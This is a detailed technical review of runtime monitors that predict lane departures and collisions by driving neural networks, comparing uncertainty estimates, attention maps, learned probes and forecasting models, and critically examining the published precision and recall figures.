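*A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique, 2025) uses Stable Diffusion, a large image-generation model, to alter camera images from SelfOracle's recorded drives. The altered image should show the same lane with a different background, snow, or a narrower road, so the steering should stay about the same. If DAVE-2's steering output changes by more than a set amount, the monitor raises an alarm.

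This approach partly answers the objection to SelfOracle, because it tests how the steering network responds to an image instead of only measuring how unusual the image is. It might detect a network that relies more on the background than on the lane, even in sunshine. Zhang and colleagues also mention MarMot, a 2024 monitor that checks similar rules while the car is driving and outperformed SelfOracle in simulated and real-world tests.

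With added snow, the Stable Diffusion monitor had a recall of 71.9%, a false positive rate of 15.0% and a precision of 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues report that it beat SelfOracle, but they compared it only with SelfOracle's results at the 1% setting. At the 5% setting, SelfOracle's variational autoencoder had a recall of 76.0% for DAVE-2 and a false positive rate of 13.4%, both better than the Stable Diffusion monitor's.

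SelfOracle's precision at that setting was only 32.9%, but this difference comes from the test data. Zhang and colleagues used 480 normal windows, while the SelfOracle result covers 2,274. With that many, a false positive rate of 15.0% would produce about 341 false alarms and reduce the new monitor's precision to 29%. Generating images takes too much computing power for use in a moving car, and Zhang and colleagues recommend their method for testing during development.

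*Bridging Human Oversight and Black-box Driver Assistance* (2025) presents LKAlert, which uses a vision-language model to try to predict, one to three seconds ahead, when the lane keeping assistance in a production car will disengage. It also gives the driver a short explanation in words. Training changed only the part of the model that produces text, not the part that processes images. Like SelfOracle, LKAlert needs no access to the steering system's internals, but it predicts a different event. Lane keeping assistance can disengage while the car is still in the middle of its lane, or stay on while the car drifts out of it.

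## Monitors that measure the steering network's own uncertainty

White-box monitors try to catch failures on familiar-looking roads by checking the steering network itself for signs of uncertainty. A DAVE-2-type network returns a steering angle with no measure of confidence, so the monitor has to derive one. It can examine which pixels influence the angle, or measure how much the angle varies between slightly different versions of the network.

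### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. A network trained only in sunshine has high epistemic uncertainty in snow, and training it on snowy roads would reduce that uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the situation. If half the recorded drivers turned left at a fork and half turned right, more recordings would not make the next driver's choice predictable from the image. Grewal and colleagues treat a network's total uncertainty as the sum of the two.

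A lane monitor mainly needs to measure epistemic uncertainty, which should be high wherever the training data were sparse. The methods below estimate it with varying success, and none requires the correct steering angle.

### Attention maps

ThirdEye, which Stocco and colleagues built in 2022, starts from the pixels that influence the steering. If f(x) is the steering angle for image x, the attention map is the gradient of the angle with respect to every pixel:

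h(x) = ∂f(x)/∂x

If brightening one pixel by 0.01 changes the angle by 0.002°, the map has the value 0.2 at that pixel. Gradients can fluctuate sharply between almost identical images, so ThirdEye uses a method called SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to n copies of the image and averages their maps:

ĥ(x) = (1/n) Σ h(x + noise)

Stocco and colleagues used 20 copies. In normal driving, the map typically has two bright clusters on the edges of the lane. In one example, a few seconds before the car left the road, much of the brightness had moved to the background.

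A monitor needs one number per image, and ThirdEye can calculate it in three ways:

- the average value of the map
- the average change from the previous map to the current one
- the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on attention maps from normal driving, as in SelfOracle but with maps in place of camera images

ThirdEye then takes either the highest or the average score in each one-second window. It fits a Gamma distribution to scores from normal driving, as SelfOracle does, and sets the threshold to accept a false alarm rate of 5%.

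It is unclear why the alarm sounds when a score rises above the threshold, since Stocco and colleagues expect the average value to fall when attention scatters. Their formula for the change between maps is also puzzling because it lets increases and decreases cancel out, so attention that moved from a lane marking to a tree could score zero. The formula would often give negative values too, which a Gamma distribution cannot represent, so their program may calculate something slightly different.

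### What ThirdEye predicted

Stocco and colleagues tested ThirdEye on 349 failures in which DAVE-2 left the track in the Udacity simulator. The failures came from 71 one-lap drives. Twenty-one drives used the darkness and weather of the original SelfOracle tests ("extreme" weather), and 30 had rain, fog or snow at ten intensities without the darkened sky ("moderate" weather). In the other 20, deliberately damaged networks drove in sunshine. Those 20 drives produced about two-thirds of the failures.

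The table shows averages over the three groups and over warnings one, two and three seconds ahead. The first three columns use the highest score in each window:

| Score | Recall | Precision | Recall, damaged networks only | Recall with averaged scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the map | 89% | 55% | 100% | 50% |
| Change between maps | 99% | 44% | 100% | 67% |
| Reconstruction error of the map | 96% | 44% | 100% | 60% |
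| SelfOracle | 86% | 31% | 74% | 61% |

The paper's headline claim is that ThirdEye predicts 98% of misbehaviours up to three seconds ahead. This figure is the change score's recall at three seconds, and more than half of the score's alarms at that setting were false.

The result for damaged networks supports monitoring the network's internals. These cars drove in sunshine, and the attention maps came from the damaged networks themselves. In one example, a network missed a right-hand bend and drove straight off the road. ThirdEye's score spiked a few seconds before the car left the road, while SelfOracle's rose only once the car was on the grass.

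But ThirdEye's perfect recall may be less impressive than it seems, because the threshold came from a sound network's drives and a damaged network may produce unusual attention maps on every image. Stocco and colleagues suggest that recall held up at three seconds because the damaged networks were always relatively uncertain. An alarm that stayed on for the whole lap would also have perfect recall. It would identify a bad network, which is useful before release, but it couldn't tell a fallback system which bend is dangerous.

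ThirdEye's reported advantage over SelfOracle in extreme weather also looks too large. Stocco and colleagues report an F3 score, which favours recall over precision, of 33 out of 100 for SelfOracle and 80 for ThirdEye's change score. However, SelfOracle's listed precision of 23% and recall of 87% would give an F3 of about 68. If the error is in the F3 rather than in the precision or recall, ThirdEye's lead in extreme weather falls from 142% to about 18%, and its overall lead from 49% to about 24%.

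### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step, so that the network does not depend too much on any one of them. Engineers normally turn it off once training ends. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on while the car drives and runs the same image through the network T times. Each pass uses a different random selection and gives a slightly different angle y_t. Their average ȳ is the steering angle, and their variance is the uncertainty score:

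s² = (1/T) Σ (y_t − ȳ)²

The theory is that each pass is a sample from the range of networks that would fit the training data. If the data determine the right steering angle well, the samples should give similar angles.

The variance also depends on how the network produces its angle. Suppose the final layer adds up contributions from many units, and dropout switches off 5% of them at random and scales up the rest to compensate. If 100 units contribute 0.1° each for one image, the angle is 10° on average, with a standard deviation of 0.23°. If only four units contribute for another image, at 2.5° each, the average is still 10°, but the standard deviation is 1.15°. The second image would get a much higher uncertainty score, even if the network had trained on thousands of similar images.

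The score also depends on the dropout rate. In this example, raising the rate from 5% to 35% roughly triples the standard deviation for the same image. A new threshold could correct for a simple change of scale, but the rate also affects how well the network drives. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that predict how a bumper deforms, calls this dependence the main criticism of the method. If the rate is too low, the variance collapses, and if it is too high, the predictions get worse. In a variant called concrete dropout, each layer learns its own rate during training, so the rate doesn't have to be chosen by hand.

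Grewal and colleagues found the same trade-off in driving. They added dropout between the layers of DAVE-2 and tried rates from 5% to 35%, of which 5% worked best. The network could not complete a lap at rates above 40%.

### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same design, trained separately on the same data. Each starts from different random weights and receives the training images in a different order. On familiar images, training should have brought them to similar answers. On unfamiliar ones, nothing in the training data forces them to agree. For N networks with angles y_n and average ȳ, the score is

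s² = (1/N) Σ (y_n − ȳ)²

Here is an invented example with five networks:

| View | Steering angles | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bend in sunshine | 4.8°, 5.1°, 5.0°, 4.9°, 5.2° | 5.0° | 0.02 |
| Bend in fog | 9°, 2°, 6°, −1°, 4° | 4.0° | 11.6 |

In sunshine, the angles differ from their average by 0.2°, 0.1°, 0°, 0.1° and 0.2°. The squares of these differences add up to 0.10, and dividing by five gives a variance of 0.02. In fog, the squares add up to 58, so the variance is 11.6, which is 580 times as large. A variance threshold of 1 would raise an alarm only in the fog.

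The two averages are similar, so a monitor that checked only the combined steering angle would not detect the change. The variance shows that the networks' predictions for the bend now differ, but not whether 4° is wrong.

If each network also estimated its own variance σ_n², the total variance would be

(1/N) Σ σ_n² + (1/N) Σ (y_n − ȳ)²

When each network in an ensemble predicts a variance as well as a steering angle, the average of the variances represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement between the predicted angles represents epistemic uncertainty. DAVE-2 predicts only the angle, so an ensemble of DAVE-2 networks measures only epistemic uncertainty.

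### The 2024 comparison

Grewal and colleagues compared dropout, ensembles, SelfOracle and ThirdEye on 265 failures from the same three groups of drives. They trained new DAVE-2 networks on more than 32,000 sunny images and kept only those that could drive several laps without leaving the track. The table shows F3 scores out of 100, averaged over warnings one, two and three seconds ahead, with the average precision and recall:

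| Monitor | Extreme weather | Moderate weather | Damaged networks | Average F3 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 networks | 100 | 90 | 93 | 94 | 96% | 94% |
| 10 networks | 87 | 93 | 95 | 92 | 79% | 96% |
| 5 networks | 87 | 89 | 93 | 90 | 78% | 94% |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 71 | 67 | 90 | 76 | 37% | 92% |
| SelfOracle | 92 | 76 | 57 | 75 | 60% | 79% |
| ThirdEye | 66 | 47 | 84 | 66 | 24% | 88% |

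The ensembles performed best overall, and an ensemble of five networks did nearly as well as one of 50. SelfOracle did worst with damaged networks, as expected, because it looks for strange images. In extreme weather, though, it beat the ensembles of five and ten networks, so the paper's conclusion that ensembles outperform it under all conditions holds only for the ensemble of 50. ThirdEye scored lower than SelfOracle in extreme weather, the reverse of the 2022 result. Grewal and colleagues attribute the changed scores to a new way of calculating the windows from each recording's actual frame rate.

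Dropout and SelfOracle tie only because F3 gives so little weight to false alarms. If precision and recall were weighted equally, their averages would give SelfOracle a score of about 68 and dropout about 53. Increasing the number of dropout passes from 32 to 128 should halve the random error in the variance estimate, but the average F3 fell from 76 to 74.

The comparison gave the new methods some advantage. Grewal and colleagues tried 63 combinations of dropout rate and number of passes, as well as 30 ensembles, and reported the best three of each. They tested only one design each of SelfOracle and ThirdEye, though with varying thresholds. SelfOracle also used its original two-number code, even though Stocco and Tonella had already achieved higher recall with a longer one.

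All the monitors did worse with longer warnings:

| Monitor | F3 at 1 s | F3 at 2 s | F3 at 3 s | Recall at 3 s | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 networks | 100 | 99 | 84 | 84% | 17.7 ms |
| 5 networks | 96 | 93 | 80 | 84% | 2.5 ms |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 81 | 79 | 69 | 83% | 13.6 ms |
| SelfOracle | 89 | 75 | 61 | 64% | 12.8 ms |
| ThirdEye | 69 | 66 | 62 | 82% | about 260 ms |

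The time given for ThirdEye is again for a comparison with the ensemble of five. The members of an ensemble ran in parallel on a processor with 16 virtual cores. A DAVE-2 network takes up only 4.7 MB, so 50 of them are easy to store. An ensemble of large planners would need much more memory and computation. *Mimir* (2025), which presents a planner that carries uncertainty estimates through to its path, notes that training several models greatly increases the cost of deployment.

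For the five networks, recall fell at three seconds because of moderate weather, where it was 70%, and damaged networks, where it was 81%. In extreme weather, recall stayed at 100% for all three warning times, perhaps because the darkness kept the alarm on for most of the lap.

### Where the false alarms came from

In the 2024 paper, the ensembles of five and ten networks had a precision of about 42% in extreme weather, or roughly 1.4 false alarms for every correct one. The ensemble of 50 had perfect precision in extreme weather, but at three seconds its precision was only 72% in moderate weather and 94% with damaged networks. The results for small ensembles do not support the abstract's claim that ensembles detected most misbehaviours "without any false alarms", even with relatively few networks.

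It is also unclear whether the false alarms came from drives in nominal or anomalous conditions. Grewal and colleagues say nominal when they describe their metrics, but when they present the results, they describe precision as measured in anomalous conditions. The ThirdEye paper contains the same two descriptions.

If extreme weather caused 20 failures and the five networks caught them all, a precision of 42% means about 28 false alarms. The threshold was meant to raise false alarms in 0.1% of nominal one-second windows, so 28 of them should take about 28,000 windows, or nearly eight hours of nominal driving. The study had one nominal recording for each group of drives. Either the threshold produced far more false alarms than intended, or many of them came from the drives in bad weather.

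The five networks' results in moderate weather are also odd. Their precision was 100% at one and two seconds but 72% at three. If false alarms came only from nominal drives, a monitor with no false alarms at one second should also have none at three, since the drives and the threshold are the same. The drop may be because drives without any correct alarms were averaged in with a precision of zero.

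The best result would be remarkable if Grewal and colleagues counted false alarms during safe stretches of the stormy laps. In that case, the ensemble of 50 warned of every failure in extreme weather and raised no false alarms. If they counted false alarms only on sunny drives, an alarm that came on when the sky darkened and stayed on could have achieved the same score.

### Whose uncertainty the ensemble measured

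A more basic problem with the 2024 comparison is that it measured the uncertainty of networks that had not driven the car. The failures came from existing recordings of other networks driving. Grewal and colleagues had to train both the ensembles and the dropout networks from scratch, and used them only to score the recorded images.

The difference is greatest for the damaged networks. The ensemble contained only undamaged networks, so its variance measured how much they disagreed about the images from the failing car's camera, not the uncertainty of the network that failed.

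This can still predict a departure. If a damaged network misses a bend, the car drifts towards the verge, and the camera records the road from an unusual position. Undamaged networks may then disagree about how sharply to steer back. The view becomes more unusual as the car nears the edge, which could explain why the ensemble of five caught all these failures one second ahead, 96% two seconds ahead and 81% three seconds ahead. A rule based on the car's position might catch many of the same drifts without any neural network.

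The result therefore supports using an ensemble to check a different steering network, but it does not show that an ensemble would predict its own failures. If the average of the five networks had steered the car, it would probably have taken many of those bends correctly and left the road elsewhere, perhaps at places where all five were wrong in the same way. To test whether an ensemble can predict its own failures, the researchers would have to let it drive and score its variance before its own departures.

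Training mistakes could be especially hard for an ensemble to detect, because if a fault in the training program damages one network, it will probably damage the other four, which the same program trained. The main evidence that ensembles can find faults inside a network comes from the drives with damaged networks, but in those drives the monitor did not share the fault.

### When all the networks are wrong together

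An ensemble gives no warning when its members agree on a wrong angle. Suppose the road bends right and the correct angle is 12°, but an old lane marking runs straight ahead. The five networks return 0.1°, −0.1°, 0.2°, 0° and −0.2°. Their variance is 0.02, the same as on the sunny bend in the table, even though the car is heading straight for the verge.

Such agreement is likely because the members have so much in common. Grewal and colleagues trained all of theirs on the same images and recorded steering angles. If following the brightest line works throughout the training data, every network can learn to do that, whatever its starting weights. Adding networks of the same kind would make the estimate of their disagreement more accurate but would not reveal the shared mistake. Training the members on different samples of the data or giving them different designs might help. Grewal and colleagues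 mention both options but tested only random starting weights.

Aleatoric uncertainty can also make the networks agree on a dangerous steering angle. Suppose that half the recorded drivers at a fork steered 10° left and half 10° right. A network trained to minimise the squared error will learn to return the average, 0°, which points the car at the barrier between the two roads. The more recordings of the fork there are in the training data, the more closely all five networks will agree on 0°, and the closer their variance will be to zero.

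A planner that produces many paths can represent the two choices separately, but it can also miss danger. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2025) presents EnDfuser, which generates 128 possible paths for each camera and lidar reading. Despite the title, EnDfuser is not an ensemble of separately trained networks. All the paths come from one diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a path step by step. EnDfuser's uncertainty score is the variance of the speeds in these paths.

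In one CARLA drive, EnDfuser changed lanes during a right turn and hit a car to its right, but the score did not spike beforehand. Wintel and colleagues suggest that insufficient, one-sided training data may explain such failures. The score also stays low if all 128 paths have similar speeds, even if they lead to different lanes.

High uncertainty scores also predicted collisions poorly. Among the 100 most uncertain moments in one full test, 83 involved other road users, but only 7 involved a collision and another 9 involved some other unsafe behaviour. Wintel and colleagues add that variance alone cannot separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a car waiting to join traffic may have several good choices of speed and be in no particular danger.

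### Uncertainty in larger planners

EnDfuser acts on its uncertainty by braking when the speed variance exceeds a threshold. On the LAV benchmark in CARLA, this raised the average driving score from 76.4 to 78.1 and reduced collisions with vehicles from 0.37 to 0.32 per kilometre. The gain in driving score is small compared with the variation between test runs, which is about four or five points. On the Longest6 benchmark, which has denser traffic, collisions also fell slightly, but the driving score dropped from 62.6 to 61.9 because the car ran out of time more often. Simply driving more slowly gave a similar gain on LAV, though again with more timeouts.

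Xiong and colleagues tested dropout and ensembles as predictors of collisions in the large planners UniAD and VAD. On recorded drives, they counted a failure when the planned path came within a metre of another road user. The variance of the path's end point across an ensemble of five networks predicted these failures with an AUROC of only 0.60 for UniAD and 0.63 for VAD, where 0.5 is chance. Dropout reached 0.64 for UniAD on recorded drives and 0.50 in closed-loop simulation.

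These tests used weaker versions of both methods than the DAVE-2 experiments did. Dropout was active in only one part of UniAD's planner, and the five networks shared the same frozen perception modules, so if those modules missed a parked car, all five planned without it. The end point of a path can also differ between networks because they choose different speeds, which may be harmless. When Xiong and colleagues had each UniAD network check its own path for collisions and counted how many found one, the AUROC rose to 0.82. The same check with a single network reached 0.79, so most of the improvement came from checking for collisions directly.

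The strongest recent evidence for dropout comes from a different kind of driving network. Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, trained a network that receives the positions of vehicles and road segments instead of camera images. It chooses among 91 combinations of steering and acceleration and gives each one a probability. With five dropout passes, they calculated the epistemic uncertainty of this choice as

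U = H(average of the five distributions) − average of the five values of H

where H is entropy, which is zero when one action is certain and highest when all are equally likely.

If there are two passes and two actions, and one pass gives left a probability of 1 while the other gives right a probability of 1, the averaged distribution is 50/50 and has an entropy of 1 bit. Each pass alone has an entropy of 0, so U is 1 bit. If both passes return 50/50, the averaged distribution and each separate distribution have an entropy of 1 bit, so U is 0. The passes produce the same distribution, in which either action is possible, so the uncertainty is aleatoric.

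Marvi and colleagues added a second measure, the variation in the network's estimate of how well the drive would go. In the most uncertain tenth of cases, vehicles collided, left the road or failed to finish 14.8 times as often as in the least uncertain tenth. In this study, dropout measured the uncertainty of the driving network itself. But the comparison covers whole episodes and combines three kinds of failure, so it doesn't show how far in advance the measure could predict that a vehicle would leave the road. The network also received exact road positions, so it did not have to find the lane in fog.

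Other recent systems use uncertainty to change how the car drives, without first raising an alarm. *SUPER-AD* (2025) estimates uncertainty for each point on an overhead map of the scene and passes these estimates to the planner, which can then account for poorly observed areas. In *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), an autonomous racing car reduced its throttle in steps as the entropy of its perception network rose, for example when cones had fallen over or visibility was poor.

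Guan and colleagues suggest switching to cautious braking or rule-based lane keeping when the network's confidence is low, but warn that its uncertainty estimates can be poorly calibrated when conditions differ from the training data. A threshold set in sunny weather may therefore be too high or too low in snow.

Monitoring a large network may not require access to its internal variables. In Advani's audit of VAD, a monitor that used the planner's internal variables reached an AUROC of 0.868, while the monitor without them reached 0.924. For LaneSegNet, a network that maps lanes from camera images, the monitor that used internal variables reached 0.780 and the one that used only the network's output reached 0.825. All four monitors learned from labelled errors, which dropout and ensembles do not require.

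## Monitors that learn from past failures or forecast the car's path

The monitors in the last two sections need no examples of failures. They raise an alarm when an image is unusual or when several networks disagree, and both signals are only indirectly linked to lane departures. Two other methods predict the failure more directly. In one, developers let the driving network fail many times, label the moments just before each failure, and train a small model to recognise similar moments. In the other, a model forecasts the quantity that defines the failure, such as the car's distance from the lane centre, and the monitor raises an alarm if the forecast crosses a limit.

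### Reading risk from inside a planner

Liang and colleagues used labelled failures to train the Structured Representation Probe, a small monitor for the planners DriveTransformer, UniAD and VAD. These planners represent a scene with separate vectors (lists of numbers) for each nearby road user, the car's own motion and plan, and parts of the road such as lanes and stop lines. The probe takes these vectors as input and leaves the planner unchanged.

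The training labels come from drives in which the planners failed. A frame is positive if a failure happens in that frame or within the next two seconds, so at 20 frames per second each failure produces up to 41 positive frames. The label does not depend on the cause of the failure, so a frame in which the planner misjudges a gap counts the same as one in which a pedestrian is about to step into the road.

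For each vector x, the probe computes a linear score

ℓ = w · x + b

with one set of weights w for road users, another for the car itself and a third for the road. It then combines the N scores in the scene by log-mean-exp pooling:

g = log[(1/N) Σ exp(ℓ)]

A standard function, 1/(1 + e^−g), turns g into a risk between 0 and 1. The exponential gives high scores far more influence than low ones, and dividing by N keeps the risk from rising just because the street is busy. In this invented example, every harmless element scores −3 and a car about to cut in scores 4:

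| Scene | Risk from the plain average | Risk without dividing by N | Risk from log-mean-exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 harmless elements | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 19 harmless, 1 dangerous | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 100 harmless elements | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| 99 harmless, 1 dangerous | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.37 |

The plain average does not reveal the dangerous car, and the version without division gives a busy but harmless street a risk of 0.83. Log-mean-exp avoids both errors, although it gives the same dangerous car half the risk in the crowded scene. The choice mattered less in the experiments than this example suggests. For DriveTransformer, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.251 with averaging and 0.261 with log-mean-exp.

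During training, the probe also had to predict which kind of failure was coming: a collision with a road user, a collision with a fixed object, or a rule violation. This extra task helped more than the pooling did. Without the task, the area was only 0.224.

### How well the probe predicted failures

Liang and colleagues trained the probe on 132 Bench2Drive routes, used another 44 to choose its settings, and tested it on the remaining 44. For the results below, the threshold allowed alarms on at most 5% of safe frames, which is three minutes in every safe hour:

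| Planner | AUROC | Share of frames before an event with an alarm | Events caught | Penalised lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 0.833 | 30.0% | 49.7% | 0.70 s |
| UniAD | 0.868 | 43.9% | 72.5% | 1.12 s |
| VAD | 0.853 | 55.9% | 71.3% | 1.23 s |

Random single-frame alarms at the same false positive rate would give a lead time of 1.17 seconds, and only VAD's lead time exceeds that. But random alarms in more realistic clusters would give only 0.20 to 0.38 seconds. The share of frames with an alarm is a fairer comparison because clustering does not affect it on average. If random alarms are on for 5% of all frames, they should also be on for about 5% of the frames before events. Before events, the probe's alarms were on for six times that share of frames with DriveTransformer and eleven times with VAD, so they did carry information about coming failures. Some of that information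 may only reflect the difficulty of the route, since a route that ends in a crash may be hard from the start.

For a car on the road, the more relevant test uses a threshold chosen in advance. Liang and colleagues fixed the thresholds on the original routes and then ran the probe on 220 new Bench2Drive routes and 20 routes from another CARLA benchmark, Leaderboard 2.0:

| Planner | New routes: false positive rate | New routes: events caught | New routes: penalised lead time | Leaderboard routes: events caught |
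|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 6.4% | 72.3% | 1.16 s | 68.4% |
| UniAD | 5.5% | 71.9% | 1.18 s | 50.0% |
| VAD | 2.7% | 69.0% | 1.07 s | 64.7% |

The probe evidently learned more than the details of its training routes. Recall for DriveTransformer even rose from 49.7% to 72.3% on the new routes. A looser threshold explains little of the rise, because recall there was still 68.1% with the false positive rate held at 5%. The mix of events on a set of routes apparently affects recall strongly.

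The probe has at most 2,300 parameters and takes 1.9 to 6.5 ms per frame on a data-centre graphics processor, or 0.2% to 2.7% of the planner's running time. Those percentages imply that DriveTransformer needs about 0.24 seconds per step and UniAD more than 0.9 seconds. The probe can't compute a risk until the planner has computed the vectors, so with UniAD on the same hardware, most of the 1.12 seconds of lead time would be gone before an alarm could sound. A simulator can hide this delay by pausing while the planner computes.

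The results cover collisions, red-light and stop-sign violations, and deviations from the route, but not lane departures. The closest events are collisions with fixed objects, such as one in which the car hit a guardrail. The part of the probe trained on fixed objects caught 67.5% to 86.7% of those collisions, depending on the planner.

When Liang and colleagues removed the road vectors from the finished DriveTransformer probe, the area under the precision-recall curve hardly changed (0.363 to 0.366), while removing the car's own vectors cut it to 0.217. The road vectors would probably matter more for predicting lane departures, but the probe would first need training labels that include them.

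### Whether a monitor needs access to the planner's internals

Liang and colleagues compared the probe with three monitors that use the planner's outputs. One measures how much the plan changes from moment to moment, and the other two test how the plan would fare if nearby traffic behaved differently. The best of the three reached an AUROC of 0.715 for DriveTransformer, compared with 0.833 for the probe. But the probe had the advantage of access to the planner's internals and training on labelled failures. Liang and colleagues do not describe training any of the other three on such failures.

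The audit by Advani separates these two advantages for VAD. It trained small networks of the same design on the same labels but gave them different inputs. One network received 24 numbers available from outside the planner: nine for the vehicle's state, three for the driving command, and twelve for the six points of the planned path. Another received 512 numbers from inside VAD's planning module, and a third received both sets. The table gives their AUROC for three of the audit's endpoints:

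| Input | Planned path touches the road's edge | Path ends over 1 m to the side of the human's | Path passes within 1 m of a road user |
|---|---|---|---|
| State, command and path | 0.818 | 0.909 | 0.703 |
| Planner's internals | 0.780 | 0.875 | 0.705 |
| Both | 0.802 | 0.903 | not listed |

The network without internal access did best at predicting boundary contact, the endpoint closest to a lane departure. None of the networks received the map that defined the label. Adding the internals to the 24 numbers did not improve prediction by a statistically clear margin for any endpoint where this was tested in the audit.

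The drop from 0.818 to 0.802 doesn't mean that VAD's internals contain nothing of value. An ideal monitor would ignore useless inputs, but a small network trained on limited data can get worse when given 512 more, because they give it many chances to fit coincidences. VAD computes its path from these same numbers, so any information in the path must also be in them in some form. The audit does undermine the common inference that if a probe predicts failures well, a monitor needs internal access. A few numbers from outside the network may predict failures just as well.

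The result also depends on which inputs the outside monitor receives. For an endpoint that combined large average errors with new collisions, a monitor given only the vehicle's state and command scored 0.753, and one given only the path and command scored 0.815. Both scored below the monitor that used the network's internals, at 0.844, but a monitor given the state, command and path together scored 0.900. Testing only one of the weaker combinations would have made internal access seem necessary. The Structured Representation Probe still lacks this test, which would train a model on the probe's failure labels but give it only the vehicle's state, the command and the planned path.

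The audit has its own limitation because a human drove the car in every recording. The car's speed and turning rate came from the human's decisions, so they partly reveal the path the human was about to take and help a monitor predict where VAD's plan will differ from it. If VAD drove, the car's state would reflect VAD's own earlier mistakes and would no longer provide this information. The recordings also contain no cases where VAD had already steered the car off centre. The outside monitor might do better or worse in closed loop, and only repeating the comparison there could show which.

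### Predicting the planner's collision loss

Xiong and colleagues scored much higher than Advani on a similar kind of near collision. Their monitor, RiskMonitor, uses loss prediction. Planners such as UniAD and VAD train partly on a collision loss, a penalty that is positive when the planned path comes too close to another road user. The penalty depends on where other road users actually go, so nobody can compute it while the car is driving, but a second network can learn to predict it from the planner's internals.

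RiskMonitor predicts only whether the penalty will be positive. The penalty's size is a poor guide to danger because it adds up overlaps between the car and other objects regardless of speed, so a gentle scrape can receive as large a penalty as a violent crash.

One version takes only the internal vectors as input, while the other also takes the distances between the planned path and each road user's predicted path, which the planner supplies. Adding the distances raised the AUROC on recorded drives from 0.824 to 0.903 for UniAD and from 0.851 to 0.907 for VAD. The internal vectors presumably contained much of this information already, but a small network could not easily extract it.

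A fixed rule that checks whether these paths overlap did well on the obvious cases. With thresholds set to catch half the failures of the planner SparseDrive, the rule had a precision of 72.8%, compared with 54.3% for the better RiskMonitor. With thresholds set to catch 70% of failures, RiskMonitor was more precise, at 36.8% compared with 15.2% for the rule, because most of the remaining failures involved no predicted overlap.

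Braking on RiskMonitor's alarms cut UniAD's collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7% in closed-loop simulation of deliberately dangerous scenarios. The version without the distances cut it to 26.5%.

A lane-keeping monitor should receive the geometry that defines the failure, such as the distance from each point of the planned path to the nearest road edge that the planner has detected. Advani's outside monitor predicted boundary contact without these distances. If the planner misplaces the edge, the distances will also be wrong, and the learned part of the monitor would have to detect signs of that error.

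### Forecasting the distance from the centre

Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, did test a monitor on lane keeping. They used recordings of DAVE-2 in the Udacity simulator from the ThirdEye study: one lap in clear weather and 30 in rain, fog or snow. Their safety metric is

y = |distance from the centre| − 5 m

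which is negative while the car is safe and reaches zero when it is 5 m from the centre of the track. At that distance, less than half a metre remains between the side of the car and the edge.

The forecasting model receives the last three seconds of this metric and of DAVE-2's steering commands, along with the type and intensity of the weather and the car's starting position. It does not receive camera images or any of DAVE-2's internal variables. The model forecasts y for each of the next three seconds, and the monitor raises an alarm if any of the three forecasts is zero or more.

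The model predicts a range because a single best guess would often be too optimistic. Suppose the limit is between 4.9 m and 5.6 m from the centre, and the model's forecast of the car's distance from the centre three seconds ahead has a median of 3.8 m, a 95th percentile of 4.9 m, and a 99.5th percentile of 5.6 m. A monitor that uses the 99.5th percentile raises an alarm, because the model predicts at least a 0.5% chance that the car will cross the limit, while one that uses the median or the 95th percentile does not.

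The model learns such percentiles from a lopsided penalty. If the true value is y and the forecast for quantile q is ŷ, the penalty is

q (y − ŷ) if the forecast is too low, and (1 − q)(ŷ − y) if it is too high.

For q = 0.995, a forecast that is 1 m too low adds 0.995 to the loss, while one that is 1 m too high adds 0.005. Training therefore raises the forecast until the true value exceeds it only about once in 200 times.

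Sharifi and colleagues compared four forecasting models. The most accurate at the upper percentiles was the Temporal Fusion Transformer, which predicts all three seconds at once and uses attention to weigh the earlier values. It detected violations as follows:

| Forecast used for the alarm | Precision | Recall | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 88.0% | 62.7% | 0.645 |
| 95th percentile | 71.4% | 91.8% | 0.892 |
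| 97.5th percentile | 67.9% | 94.9% | 0.912 |
| 99.5th percentile | 60.5% | 98.5% | 0.927 |

The most cautious setting missed almost no failures but raised about two false alarms for every three correct ones. Each forecast took about 2 ms on a data-centre graphics processor.

The test counts a forecast as correct if the car crosses the limit at any point in the next three seconds, even just one second later, or if it is already past the limit and stays there. Recall is therefore not the share of departures predicted a full three seconds ahead. The test data were also close to the training data. Sharifi and colleagues cut the laps into 175 episodes averaging 17.5 seconds, trained the models on the earlier part of each episode and tested them on the last part, so the training data included the beginning of every test drive. Testing on whole laps held back from training would have been harder.

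A second experiment used far more data, from 1,996 simulated runs of an aircraft taxiing along a runway under the control of a small vision network. For the same 5 m limit, the Temporal Fusion Transformer at the 99.5th percentile reached 92.4% precision and almost 100% recall. The larger dataset may have helped, but many of the violations were also easy to forecast. The vision network often mistook a parallel line more than 5 m away for the centreline and followed it, so the aircraft stayed in violation for a long time. For a limit on the aircraft's heading, where violations were less common, recall was 93.2% but precision was only 30.8%. Lengthening the forecast from 3 to 12 seconds generally made violations harder to predict.

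The obvious alternative to a learned forecast is the time to lane crossing, which an engineer can calculate from the car's offset and sideways speed without training a model. Sharifi and colleagues compared their four models only with one another. A learned model could do better than the formula if the network tends to weave. For example, if the car regularly drifts a metre to the right and then corrects itself, the formula would predict a departure each time, but a model trained on such drives could learn that the car usually comes back.

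Neither method can predict that the steering network is about to miss a bend, because neither takes the shape of the road ahead as an input. A car that continues straight at 30 mph from the start of a bend with a 50 m radius is 5 m off centre after about 1.7 seconds. Its offset and steering look normal before the bend, so these inputs cannot give a three-second warning. The curvature of the road ahead, taken from a map, would be a natural input to add.

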